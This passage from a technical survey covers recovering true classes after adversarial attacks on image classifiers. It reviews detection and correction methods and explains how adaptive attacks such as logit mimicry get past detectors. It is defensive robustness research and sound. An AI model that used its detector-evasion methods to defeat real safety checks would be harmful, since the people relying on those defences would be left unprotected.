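The corrected probability of "stop" is 0.15 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.70 = 70%. "Yield" gets 21% and "speed limit" 9%. If the matrix were the same for every image and the classifier output only a label, this would be a table like PRAC's. For a clean image, the diagonal entries should be close to 1 to preserve the classifier's answer, so the diagonal can also be used to detect attacks. Here the entry for the predicted class is only 0.10, which suggests an attack.

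In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues left an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier unchanged and trained only the transition network, using images attacked with ten steps of PGD. The classifier, a ResNet-18, was right about 88.98% of clean images and none of the attacked ones. With the transition network, accuracy on clean images was 89.01%, so the correction cost nothing there. The table gives the accuracy on attacked images, including the results when they attached the same transition network to two other classifiers:

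| Classifier | PGD, 40 steps | AutoAttack | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 81.07% | 79.90% | 77.89% |
| VGG-19 | 71.93% | 68.62% | 70.91% |
| Wide ResNet | 72.08% | 69.13% | 71.12% |

The transition network transfers far better than the network that corrects scores. After training on PGD alone, it handled CW nearly as well, whereas Li, Xie and colleagues' network fell from 75.4% to 10.3%. Moving to another classifier lowered performance by only about 7 to 11 points. Ten classes are easier than 1,000, but the more important difference is probably that the transition network takes the image as input, and an image of a stop sign still looks like a stop sign after any of these attacks.

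The matrix may be replacing the classifier rather than correcting it. If every row of the matrix is the same, the classifier's output has no effect on the result, and the transition network is a second classifier. Zhou and colleagues also trained the two networks together against attacks on the whole system. The combination then labelled 82.72% of clean images correctly, but its classifier alone labelled 8.67% correctly, below the 10% expected from guessing. The matrix in that version is therefore very unlikely to record which classes an attack turns into which.

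Joint training improved accuracy, though mostly by a small amount. Against attacks on the whole system, accuracy was 44.83% under PGD and 39.43% under AutoAttack, compared with 42.38% and 39.01% for ordinary adversarial training. Two ResNet-18s trained side by side in the ordinary way did not produce the same improvement, so the extra weights don't fully explain it. The matrix may limit the method because its size grows with the square of the number of classes, from 100 entries for CIFAR-10 to a million for ImageNet, and Zhou and colleagues tested only up to 200 classes.

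*RePAIR* (Brosch and Maag, 2026) addresses a different kind of attack, backdoors in networks that label each pixel of an image. It also infers which class was changed into which, and then shifts the affected pixels back towards the original class.

### Two labels for every class

Doubling the labels builds the class map into the classifier. For a problem with *K* classes, the classifier has 2*K* outputs. Label *i* stands for a clean image of class *i*, and label *K* + *i* stands for an attacked image whose true class is *i*. *Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail* (2020) gives a training procedure for such a classifier. It attacks every batch of images using the classifier's current weights, adds *K* to the labels of the attacked copies, and trains on both the clean and attacked images. When the trained classifier outputs a label above *K*, the system can flag an attack and subtract *K* to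 get the true class.

The second set of labels is only useful if it covers attacks the classifier hasn't seen. *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training* (Levi and Kontorovich, 2023) uses targeted PGD with a random target for each training image, because untargeted attacks might cover only a small part of what an attack can do to a class. The system compares classes by the higher of each class's two probabilities. It was 95.01% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, whereas adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy considerably.

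Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, tested what a classifier learns from doubled labels. They trained it to put every clean image under its clean label and every PGD image under its attacked label. It did surprisingly well on clean and PGD images, but its accuracy collapsed under AutoAttack. The classifier had learned to recognise PGD rather than what an attacked cat or truck looks like in general.

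To fix this, they label a clean cat image mostly "cat" and partly "attacked cat", and an attacked cat image mostly "attacked cat" and partly "cat". When the classifier does not clearly identify an image as clean or attacked, it can then fall back on the other "cat" label. On CIFAR-10, this raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 82.92% to 88.81% on clean images and from 46.74% to 58.61% under AutoAttack. However, in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) cut the 58.61% to 29.52% with an attack that targets both labels.

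### Separating the attack from the class

The evidence so far suggests that maps using only the scores depend heavily on patterns specific to the training attack, while a map that also takes the image as input can draw on more stable information. *A Data-driven Adversarial Examples Recognition Framework via Adversarial Feature Genomes* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar split among the layers of a network.

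At each layer of the classifier, the method sorts the activity into four groups and generates a small picture of the pattern that each group responds to most strongly. The stack of these pictures is the image's "adversarial feature genome". A second network uses the stack to predict whether the image has been attacked and what its original class is.

Chen and colleagues then trained on three layers at a time, using photographs of 102 kinds of flower. The first row of the table covers several attacks and classifiers together, and the second covers FGSM.

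| | Shallow layers | Middle layers | Deep layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the attack | 92.36% | 89.17% | 80.05% |
| Detecting it and naming the class | 43.89% | 73.87% | 93.45% |

The early layers respond to edges and textures, where the attack's pixel changes show up, and the later layers respond to whole objects. A detector can therefore be excellent at spotting attacks and still be nearly useless for recovering the true class. The class scores come from the end of the network, so they should be a reasonable place to look for the true class, though they reduce everything in the deep layers to one number per class.

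With all the layers, the combined accuracy on the flowers averaged 84.6% across three classifiers and four attacks. The individual results average 76.9% on a set with 101 object classes and 63.7% on one with 256, but Chen and colleagues report lower averages of 75.25% and 59.53% in their text. Some of these results involve little recovery. After FGSM, VGG-16 alone still labelled 79.80% of the flowers correctly, and the second network's combined accuracy was 79.70%. DeepFool is a fairer test of recovery because it left VGG-16 with no correct answers, and the combined accuracy was 79.50%.

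Networks trained on one attack and tested on another reached between 60% and 95% on the flowers, with most of the weak results involving DeepFool or CW. The tables are inconsistent about which classifier and attack some of the figures belong to, so only the overall range is reliable. The drop is still much smaller than the fall to 0.0% in the correction of scores. The drawback is the computation required, because each image needs its own set of generated pictures, with 100 optimisation steps for each group.

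Fingerprints could also be used to identify which attack altered an image. *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification Model* (Ko and Moon, 2021) does this by averaging the activity of a late layer over clean images of each class, then comparing a new image's activity with the average for its predicted class. An image labelled "cat" should produce activity similar to that of clean cat images, and how it differs indicates the attack. On CIFAR-10, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) used 17 numbers from this comparison to sort images into clean ones and seven kinds of attack. It recognised 96.82% of attacked images as attacked and 96.02% of clean images as clean.

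The method could help a defender choose a network that recovers the true class, though it doesn't identify the class itself. The defender could train one correction network for PGD and another for CW, then use the fingerprint to choose between them. Nobody seems to have tried this. It would help least with the attacks whose fingerprints are hardest to tell apart. Ko and Moon note that an earlier study had to treat CW, DeepFool and one variant of PGD as a single type. If an attack was missing from the training set, the defender would still end up using a correction network trained for a different attack.

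## A second model that chooses among the remaining classes

Networks that correct class scores are trained on attacked images and often fail on attacks not included in their training data. A defender can avoid this by training a second model only on clean images. When the detector flags an image, the second model takes the image itself as input and picks the most plausible class other than the adversarial one.

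*Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Wang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) uses one such model, a generative adversarial network (GAN), for both detection and correction. A GAN is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into artificial images, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish these from real ones.

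### How the GAN scores a class

In this type of GAN, known as AC-GAN, the generator also receives a class and must produce an image of it. For an image *x*, the discriminator computes the probability *D*(*x*) that the image is real and a probability *p*(*c* | *x*) for each class *c*. Training rewards the discriminator for getting both right, and rewards the generator for images that the discriminator classifies as real and assigns to the requested class.

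If the classifier labels the image as class *a*, the GAN provides three scores:

- *D*(*x*), which is low if the image looks unlike the clean training images.
- *p*(*a* | *x*), which is low if the discriminator disagrees with the classifier.
- The smallest squared difference between the image and anything the generator can produce for class *a*.

Suppose an attack has made the classifier label a 6 as a 7. The generator then has to reproduce the 6 while drawing only 7s, which leaves a large difference between the image and its reproduction. Using this difference to detect attacks works fairly well on digits. On CIFAR-10, the generator could not reproduce even clean images well, and the search took 12.9 seconds per image, compared with 0.002 seconds for the discriminator. The best detector for CIFAR-10 therefore uses only the discriminator and flags an image when log *D*(*x*) + log *p*(*a*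 | *x*) falls below a threshold.

To correct a flagged image, Wang and colleagues remove *a* from the discriminator's list and choose the most probable remaining class. This step does not use the generator. The discriminator is in effect a second classifier, and for CIFAR-10 its design resembles that of the ResNet-18 it corrects.

### Correction rates

Wang and colleagues attacked only images that the classifier had labelled correctly. They used CW at two strengths, with randomly chosen target classes. The low-confidence attack stops as soon as the target class overtakes the others, and the high-confidence attack continues until the target's probability exceeds 90%. The rates below are for the true class and include only attacks that the detector caught.

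| Method | MNIST, high confidence | MNIST, low confidence | CIFAR-10, high confidence | CIFAR-10, low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator, all classes | 89.5% | 88.2% | 82.7% | 81.9% |
| Discriminator, adversarial class excluded | 89.6% | 88.2% | 84.2% | 83.2% |
| Defense-GAN, all classes | 92.5% | 92.7% | 20.9% | 20.8% |
| Defense-GAN, adversarial class excluded | 93.1% | 92.9% | 32.7% | 37.8% |
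| pix2pix, all classes | 95.0% | 96.7% | 85.4% | 85.7% |
| pix2pix, adversarial class excluded | 96.1% | 96.7% | 86.3% | 87.9% |

The discriminator did slightly better against the high-confidence attack, which is an advantage over counter-attacks, since those work best on images just past the classifier's decision boundary. Its rates on CIFAR-10 are otherwise similar to the 87.7% that Morimoto and colleagues' single counter-attack reached for CW images aimed at the fifth-ranked class. The evidence is narrow because Wang and colleagues also tested detection on FGSM and on a set with 200 classes but report no correction rates for either.

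Excluding the adversarial class raised the discriminator's rate by at most 1.6 points, probably because the same network also detects the attacks. It flags an image largely because *p*(*a* | *x*) is low, so it would seldom have chosen *a* anyway. This overlap also inflates the correction rates, since they leave out attacks that fooled the discriminator too. The published detection scores imply that the detector caught 94% to 95% of these attacks on CIFAR-10, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 20%. At that detection rate, about 79% of all attacked images would get the right label.

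With a discriminator this good, it may be better to keep the adversarial class as an option, because excluding it guarantees an error whenever a correctly labelled clean image is flagged by mistake. Keeping it loses at most 1.6 correct answers per 100 attacked images, so it improves accuracy on flagged images if more than about 1.6% of them are clean ones that both networks would label correctly.

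The most accurate variant, pix2pix, cleans the image and returns it to the original classifier. Wang and colleagues trained its generator to restore clean images from copies with random noise, so training needs no attacked images either. Defense-GAN, an earlier method, also gives the classifier a reconstruction, but it has to search for random numbers that produce a similar image. On CIFAR-10, Defense-GAN's squared error was about ten times that of pix2pix, and the objects in its example images were unrecognisable.

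Training pix2pix without noise gave comparable results. Redrawing the image may therefore be enough to destroy CW's small changes, much as an average filter or JPEG compression can. If so, the method could do worse against attacks that make larger changes.

### Searching for the best reconstruction

Ghosh, Losalka and Black (2018), in *Resisting Adversarial Attacks Using Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, use a model that can also conclude that an image has no class to recover. An autoencoder has an encoder *f*, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers called a latent code, and a decoder *g*, which turns a code back into an image. Theirs has one fixed centre μ per class, and training minimises

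‖*x* − *g*(*f*(*x*) + *noise*)‖² + α‖*f*(*x*) − μ‖²,

where μ is the centre of the image's true class. The first term makes the decoder reproduce the image from a slightly disturbed code, and the second pulls the code towards the centre.

To classify an image, the system encodes it and picks the nearest centre. It flags the image if the code is too far from that centre or if the decoded image differs too much from the input. If an attacker moves the code of a 4 into the region for 9s, the image will usually fail the second check, because the decoder then produces a 9.

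Recovery uses only the decoder:

1. Start one search at each class centre.
2. Adjust the code until the decoded image is as close as possible to the flagged one.
3. Keep the code with the smallest error over all the searches, and answer with the class of the nearest centre.
4. Reject the image if that code is too far from the centre or the error is too large.

The fourth step separates attacked images from "fooling images", such as visual noise that a classifier confidently labels as a digit. An attacked 4 is still close to a real 4, which the decoder can draw, but no digit is close to visual noise, so every search on noise should end with a large error. The same check might also reject objects from unknown classes.

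The searches include the adversarial class, so the method relies on the true class fitting better. Let *e* be the smallest error for the true class on the clean image, and *e*′ the smallest for any other class. An attack of length ‖η‖ can raise *e* and lower *e*′ by at most ‖η‖ each. The true class therefore still has the smallest error if *e*′ − *e* > 2‖η‖, provided that the searches find the best codes.

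On MNIST digits attacked with FGSM, Ghosh and colleagues recovered the true class for 97% of detected images when each pixel shifted by 0.06, and for 87% when it shifted by 0.30. The inequality can't explain the 87%. A shift of 0.30 in all 784 pixels has a length of 8.4, so the gap between the errors would have to exceed 16.8. Tramèr (2022) notes in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that even 8.9 is much larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. The method probably succeeded because FGSM's changes rarely resemble another digit, but an attack aimed at the decoder could produce changes that do.

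These recovery rates also seem to come from a version without the fourth step, which Ghosh and colleagues describe as optional when a system isn't expected to face fooling images. They separately optimised random noise to pass as each digit. The system rejected most of the resulting images, and the optimisation had turned the rest into legitimate images of the target digit. They don't report how many attacked digits the fourth step would also have rejected. A strong attack alone could easily push the error over the threshold.

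The system falsely flagged 181 of the 10,000 clean MNIST test digits, and the decoder search classified 110 of them correctly. The published accuracies imply that the encoder had already labelled 170 of the 181 correctly, so keeping its labels would have given 60 more right answers than the search. A method that always excludes the encoder's label could have got at most the other 11 right.

### The nearest-neighbour result

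A much simpler second model seems to beat all of these. In *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Thakur, Ding and Li (2020) give each attacked image the label of the most similar image in a reference set. They first compress the images with principal component analysis, which cuts CIFAR-10 images from 3,072 numbers to 300. The method found the true class of 98.29% of attacked images on CIFAR-10 and 98% on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. The only attack in this test was GAP, a universal perturbation.

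Thakur and colleagues don't say what the reference set contained, but it almost certainly included the unattacked originals, because nearest-neighbour search is poor at classifying CIFAR-10 photographs it has not seen before. Abouelnaga, Ali and colleagues (2016) measured an accuracy of 33.9% on clean test images, and 41.8% with the best compression, in *CIFAR-10*. An attack can hardly make unseen images that much easier to classify.

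Thakur and colleagues justify the method by the small distance between an attacked image and its original, which helps only if the method has access to the original. The 98% therefore measures how well the method matches an image with its own unattacked copy. Such matching could help someone label attacked versions of a known collection for retraining, which was the team's aim. A car that photographs a new stop sign has no unattacked copy of that photograph, so the rate would probably be closer to 40%.

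### Whether the second model is harder to fool

A high correction rate doesn't show that the second model is robust, because the attack targeted a different model. CW tailors its changes to one network, so an ordinary second ResNet-18 trained separately on the same images might also correct many of the attacked images. Wang and colleagues did not compare the discriminator with such a network.

Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the detector. With no limit on the size of the change, the attacker could get every image past both the classifier and the detector, so none reached the correction step. This took larger changes and more steps than fooling the classifier alone. The printed formula for the attack has the wrong sign and would make the detector more likely to flag the images, but this is presumably a misprint, since the attack worked.

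Ghosh and colleagues tried a similar attack on 100 images from each digit class, aiming at every other class. The system either classified each resulting image correctly or rejected it. Their attack targeted the encoder and the two thresholds, so it did not test the decoder search that recovers the true class.

Chen, Xie and Zhu (2020) later developed an attack on this kind of search in *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond*. They say it also applies to the mixture autoencoder, but they tested it only on Defense-GAN and ABS. ABS has one autoencoder per class and picks the class whose autoencoder best reproduces the image. Both defences had "holes", which are codes that decode to images unlike those of the intended classes. Ghosh and colleagues had argued that such holes would be rare near the class centres in their model.

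A better generator can make the classifier easier to fool. When Chen and colleagues lengthened ABS's codes from 8 numbers to 32, the average change needed to fool it on MNIST fell from 4.85 to 3.90. With longer codes, an autoencoder trained only on 3s could also produce 5s, so a good reconstruction was weaker evidence of the class. ABS was still about as robust as an adversarially trained classifier. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented thirteen defences, including another classifier based on a variational autoencoder.

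### Whether it should replace the classifier

If the second model is more accurate on attacked images, using it for every image would also correct the attacks the detector misses. A classifier with a detector and a corrector always gives an answer, so the combined system is also a classifier, and its results need the same scrutiny as those of any robust classifier.

Tramèr proves that a detector alone is enough to build a robust classifier. Suppose a system labels a clean image correctly, and either flags or correctly labels every version of it within distance ε. If an attacker changes the image by at most ε/2 and the system flags the result, the defender searches within ε/2 of the flagged image for one that the system doesn't flag. The clean original is one such image. Any image the search finds is within ε of the original, so the system must label it correctly.

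The search is far too slow to use with neural networks, but the proof gives a way to check claims about detectors. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. The claims for one of these, by Miller and colleagues, implied 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a distance where the best known classifier reached 30%. Tramèr suspects that most such detectors were tested against attacks that were too weak. Wang and colleagues report that they detect attacks better than Miller and colleagues' method does, so the same caution applies to their results.

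The reasons to keep the original classifier are its accuracy on clean images and, in some cases, its speed. The ResNet-18 correctly classified 92.84% of clean CIFAR-10 images, and Wang and colleagues don't report the discriminator's accuracy on them. Speed is a reason to avoid running a search on every image, but not a reason to avoid the discriminator. Ghosh and colleagues say that their decoder could classify every image, but that they use it only on flagged ones because the search is slow.

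Some researchers use a generative model as the only classifier. *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion* (2022) searches for the best reconstruction in every class and picks the class with the lowest loss. More recent methods use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. These methods add noise to the input image, remove it once for each class, and choose the class whose result is closest to the input.

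*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) describes these diffusion classifiers as robust but too slow for a full evaluation on ImageNet, because the computation grows with the number of classes. Their slowness would matter less if they ran only on flagged images. If attacks were rare, Morimoto and colleagues' detector, with its 13.4% false-alarm rate, would flag about one image in seven.

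## Correction by adding noise, and attackers who know about it

A second model can be used to recover the true class because the attack targeted a different network. Adding random noise may also recover it, using only the original classifier. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) adds noise to an image many times and measures how the class scores change. The paper argues that an attack fits one exact image so closely that noise partly undoes it, moving the scores back towards the true class. The method uses the same measurement to detect the attack and to recover the true class.

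### How the noise test works

Let *y* be the class that the classifier predicts for an image *x*. For every other class *z*, let *G*(*z*, *x*) be the score of *z* minus the score of *y*. This gap is negative, since *y* has the highest score. The test has four steps:

1. Add random noise to the image many times, and average *G*(*z*, *x* + *noise*) over the noisy copies.
2. Subtract the gap without noise, *G*(*z*, *x*), to get the shift.
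3. Standardise the shift: *S*(*z*) = (shift − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the same shift in clean images of class *y*.
4. Compare *S*(*z*) with a threshold τ. Each pair of classes has its own μ, σ and τ.

The system flags the image if *S*(*z*) − τ is at least zero for any class. It then assigns the image the class with the largest difference, so a flagged image never keeps its adversarial class.

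In this invented example, an attack has made a classifier label a stop sign "speed limit":

| | Stop | Yield | No entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap without noise | −4.0 | −3.0 | −8.0 |
| Average gap with noise | −0.5 | −2.0 | −3.5 |
| Shift | 3.5 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| μ and σ for clean speed-limit signs | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 2.5 and 1.0 |
| Standardised shift, *S* | 6.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Threshold, τ | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
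| *S* − τ | 3.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |

Only "stop" passes its threshold, so the system flags the image and classifies it as "stop". Without noise, "yield" has the second-highest score. "No entry" has the largest raw shift, but clean speed-limit signs also shift strongly towards "no entry".

All three gaps are still negative with noise, so simply classifying the noisy copies would still give "speed limit". Roth and colleagues observed the same thing on CIFAR-10, where adding noise to attacked images raised the probability of the true class faster than that of any other class but never made it the most probable. Morimoto and colleagues had much more success with a plain vote among noisy copies, probably because their attacks stopped just past the decision boundary. Roth and colleagues' PGD attacks ran for 20 steps and left images slightly further from the nearest boundary than clean images were (0.37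 against 0.27 on average), so a detector that looks for images close to a boundary would miss them.

### Results before anyone attacked the test

Roth and colleagues used three kinds of noise at several strengths, with 256 noisy copies for each combination, and took a majority vote on whether to flag the image. The single best combination with fewer copies did nearly as well and was about ten times faster. These are their results on CIFAR-10 with PGD attacks of up to 8/255 per pixel:

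| Classifier | Clean images flagged | Attacked images flagged | Clean accuracy, before and after | Accuracy under attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 0.2% | 99.1% | 96.2%, 96.0% | 2.6%, 92.7% |
| Seven-layer network | 0.8% | 95.0% | 93.8%, 93.6% | 3.9%, 89.5% |
| Four-layer network | 1.4% | 93.8% | 73.5%, 71.0% | 14.5%, 67.6% |

On five ImageNet networks, the test flagged at least 99.6% of attacked images and at most 1.9% of clean ones. The correction results cover only CIFAR-10.

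The corrected accuracies come from a more elaborate rule than the example's. For each predicted class, Roth and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict the true class from the nine standardised shifts. They trained these classifiers on PGD images, so the rule is a learned class map that uses shifts instead of scores. It also worked on attacks that weren't in the training data. On the seven-layer network, accuracy was 92.9% under a PGD attack with a different distance limit and 77.9% under CW.

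On the wide ResNet, the defence gains 90.1 points on attacked images and loses 0.2 on clean ones, so it would help if more than about 0.2% of inputs were attacked. The break-even point for Morimoto and colleagues' detector and counter-attack was 13.1%.

All of this assumes that the attacker does not know about the noise test. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) had already bypassed ten detectors, and researchers had come to expect defences to be tested against an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of how it works.

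Roth and colleagues did include such a test. They ran PGD on the average loss over 100 noisy copies, so that the wrong label would survive the noise, and allowed up to 5% false alarms. On the wide ResNet, detection fell to 71.4% and accuracy to 56.0%. That still looked respectable beside an adversarially trained version of the same network, which scored 55.2% under ordinary PGD and had lower clean accuracy (87.3% against 91.7%).

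### Imitating a clean image

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* explains why this attack was weaker than it needed to be. The shift is the average gap with noise plus the classifier's lead without noise. For "stop" in the example, that is −0.5 + 4.0 = 3.5. A large shift can therefore mean that noise easily changes the prediction, or that the classifier was unusually confident before noise was added.

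CW images sit close to the decision boundary, so adding noise changes their predicted label. PGD keeps raising the wrong class's score, so the model's unusually high confidence reveals PGD images. Roth and colleagues' own adaptive attack made the label resistant to noise but still maximized confidence. To pass the test, an attacked image needs both ordinary confidence and an ordinary response to noise.

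Two teams independently built attacks on this principle. They changed the image until its scores, with and without noise, resembled those of a clean image from the wrong class, rather than making the wrong class win by as much as possible. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) call this logit mimicry in *Are Odds Really Odd?*. They tested it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the same limit of 8/255, against the noise test and a small neural network trained to spot attacks from the same scores. The table gives the range over four noise strengths, with thresholds that flag 5% of clean images.

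| Attack | Flagged by the noise test | Flagged by the trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with a CW loss | 55.4% to 99.9% | 99.0% to 100% |
| The same, averaged over noisy copies | 48.8% to 88.2% | 81.6% to 99.6% |
| Logit mimicry | 0.0% to 2.2% | 0.0% to 1.6% |

Flagging 5% of images at random would have caught more of the mimicry attacks than either detector did.

*On Adaptive Attacks*, by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, tested the defence with Roth and colleagues' own code, on the wide ResNet for which Roth's team had reported 71.4% detection. An attack that matched the scores of a clean image but ignored the noise cut detection to 17%. A stronger version of the test, which combined ten kinds of noise, caught only 10%, because using more kinds of noise requires looser thresholds to keep false alarms down. When the attack also matched the scores under noise, detection fell to 0%, and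 every attacked image still fooled the classifier. The defence then corrects nothing, and its false alarms still reduce accuracy on clean images.

An image that passes the detector never reaches the correction step. Mimicry attacks also seem to remove the evidence that correction relies on. Hosseini and colleagues plotted the average class probabilities as they added more noise. For ordinary attacks on their network, the true class was the most probable over a range of noise levels, but they found no such range for mimicry attacks. This suggests that the drift towards the true class was a side effect of how standard attacks work, though it isn't a direct test of Roth and colleagues' rule, which only needs the true class to become more probable, not the most probable.

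Retraining did not protect the detector from attacks aimed at it. Hosseini and colleagues trained a detector on mimicry images, and it caught 62.7% of them. When they aimed the attack at both the new detector and the classifier, the detector caught 1.7% of the resulting images. After 25 rounds of attacking and retraining, the final detector caught 83.1% of the original mimicry images but only 2.9% of those aimed at it.

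An adversarially trained classifier may be an exception, because its scores are much harder to match with small changes. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues leave open whether the noise test would hold up on one.

### What mimicry implies for class maps

Mimicry threatens any recovery method that uses only the scores. Suppose an attacker gives a stop sign exactly the same scores as a clean speed-limit sign. The network that Li, Xie and colleagues trained to correct scores would receive the same input for both signs and would have to give the same answer. If it keeps the clean sign's label, as it is trained to do, it also labels the stop sign "speed limit". A real attack matches the scores only approximately, and nobody seems to have tried one on this network. But the network's 75.4% recovery rate under PGD depends on traces such as an inflated score for "manhole cover", which mimicry is designed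 to avoid.

A label-only table such as PRAC is even easier to defeat, because an attacker can erase the pattern it relies on by choosing targets at random. This argument does not apply to methods that use the image itself, because they have access to more than the scores.

### Triggering the correction on purpose

An attacker who knows that the system excludes the predicted class only has to make the detector flag an image that the classifier still labels correctly. The system then rules out the true class, so its answer must be wrong.

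A detector that counts the steps to the decision boundary flags images that are close to it. An attacker only has to bring an image near the boundary, without crossing it, and the defender's counter-attack can then push it across. The recovery step could make the classifier easier to fool than it would be without one. Experiments that use only images the classifier already gets wrong, like those of Morimoto and colleagues and of Al-Afandi and Horváth, can't reveal this weakness.

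*ATAC* (2025), which presents a correction method for the image-and-text model CLIP, does test an attack of this general kind. The method corrects an image only when a measured signal passes a threshold. The "lure" attack raises that signal to trigger the correction and also maximises the error of the corrected answer.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

If informed attackers can get past today's detectors, the obvious remedy is a better detector. Tramèr's theorem, used earlier to check published claims, shows how hard one would be to build. Its proof also contains a complete method for recovering the true class.

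The theorem shows how to turn a detector that is robust at distance ε into a classifier that is robust at ε/2. When the detector flags an image, the classifier searches within ε/2 of it for an image that the detector accepts. The attack and the search each move the image by at most ε/2, so any image the classifier finds is within ε of the clean original and its label is correct. The classifier is right under attack at ε/2 on at least as many images as the detector was robust on at ε.

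The idea comes from error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect any two errors, because two flips never turn one valid message into the other. The receiver can correct only one error, by choosing the nearest valid message.

The search is class recovery in the strict sense, since it starts from a flagged image and ends with the true class. It resembles a counter-attack, except that it stops when the detector accepts the image rather than when the label changes. This stopping rule provides the guarantee. It also makes false alarms less harmful, because a clean image that the detector wrongly flags may still get its correct label.

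The search is hard to carry out. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and with a limit of 4/255 each can take up to nine levels, so there are up to 9³⁰⁷² candidates. The search can stop at the first image the detector accepts, but for a neural network even finding one is an optimisation problem with no reliable solution. An attacker faces the same problem of finding a nearby image that the detector accepts. The guarantee also holds only if the detector is robust. With the noise test, the search could easily find a mimicry image and return its wrong class.

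Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector flags any image that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2. Because this includes clean images near a boundary, clean accuracy falls to the level of the classifier's accuracy under attack. The best certified results, which come with a mathematical proof for each image, fit this factor of two closely. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255, and one certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

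Of the 14 detectors Tramèr examined, Roth and colleagues' test was one of only two whose claims did not imply an implausibly good classifier. Their results implied at least 66% accuracy at 4/255, below the 79% that the best known classifier already reached. The test still failed against mimicry, so although the theorem can expose implausibly strong claims, it cannot confirm that a more modest claim is true.

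### Defences that adapt at test time

Some defences skip detection and try to reverse a possible attack on every input. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-examined nine methods that run an iterative computation, usually an optimisation, for each input. None was significantly better than an ordinary robust classifier, and four made their underlying classifier less accurate under attack.

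Two of the nine closely resemble the recovery methods in earlier sections. Wu and colleagues' hedge defence is a counter-attack that increases the classifier's loss for all classes at once. They expected this to barely affect a correct label but easily change a wrong one, because misclassified images have stronger gradients. Mao and colleagues train a separate network to recognise altered versions of the same picture, then adjust the image until the network's outputs for its altered versions are consistent. For contrast, the table also includes Alfarra and colleagues' method, which strengthens whichever class the classifier already predicts, and Yoon and colleagues' method, which cleans the image with a generative model. All the figures are accuracies on CIFAR-10 under attacks of up to 8/255.

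| Defence | Originally reported | Found by Croce and colleagues | Same classifier without the defence | Computation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46 times |
| Mao and colleagues | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407 times |
| Alfarra and colleagues | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8 times |
| Yoon and colleagues | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176 times |

Yoon and colleagues' method is the only one of the nine with a large gain over its own classifier, which had no protection. At 33.7%, it is far less accurate than the adversarially trained classifiers in the other rows. Alfarra and colleagues' method can rarely change a label because it only reinforces the existing one. It appeared to help because it flattened the gradients and scores that attacks rely on. An attack that used only the predicted labels worked equally well against the defended and undefended classifiers.

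The original tests were too easy partly because several teams attacked the classifier alone and then passed the images to the defended system. AutoAttack made the tests even easier because it returns the original image when it fails to fool the classifier, which meant that many of the supposedly attacked images were clean. A defence by Kang and colleagues had an accuracy of 60.9% on images from AutoAttack. When Croce and colleagues used an attack that always returns its strongest attempt, accuracy fell to 52.2%, below the 53.9% of the undefended classifier.

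Croce and colleagues recommend attacking the full system, including its optimisation, and averaging over any randomness. They also recommend using black-box attacks to check for misleading gradients. An adaptive attack that does worse than a generic one is a warning sign, and they found one in the original evaluation of Mao and colleagues' method.

### Evaluations since 2025

Detector studies now often follow this advice. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) and *GraphRectify* (2026) both include attackers who know the detector and try to fool it and the classifier together. *Learning to Verify* (2026) says that a credible evaluation should attack each detector directly and report how often the attack succeeds, so that a detector doesn't look strong only because the attack was weak. These standards concern detection, so a system that meets them could still have a fragile recovery step.

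Defences that clean or correct the image still lose much of their accuracy when the attacker knows about them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested simple defences for AI agents that read web-shop pages. With added noise, accuracy was 39.6% against an attacker who didn't know the defence and 12.1% against one who did. With JPEG compression, it was 40.0% and 8.3%. Keeping the defence secret may not help much, since *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that attacks built against one image-cleaning model also worked on others.

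An evaluation that attacks the full system can still overestimate its robustness. *TARO* (2026) re-examined CLIPure, a defence that optimises each image before CLIP classifies it. If the attacker's gradient leaves out how the optimisation itself responds to changes in the image, the defence looks robust only because the gradient is incomplete. *TARO* concludes that the attack has to include the whole computation, not that such defences are useless.

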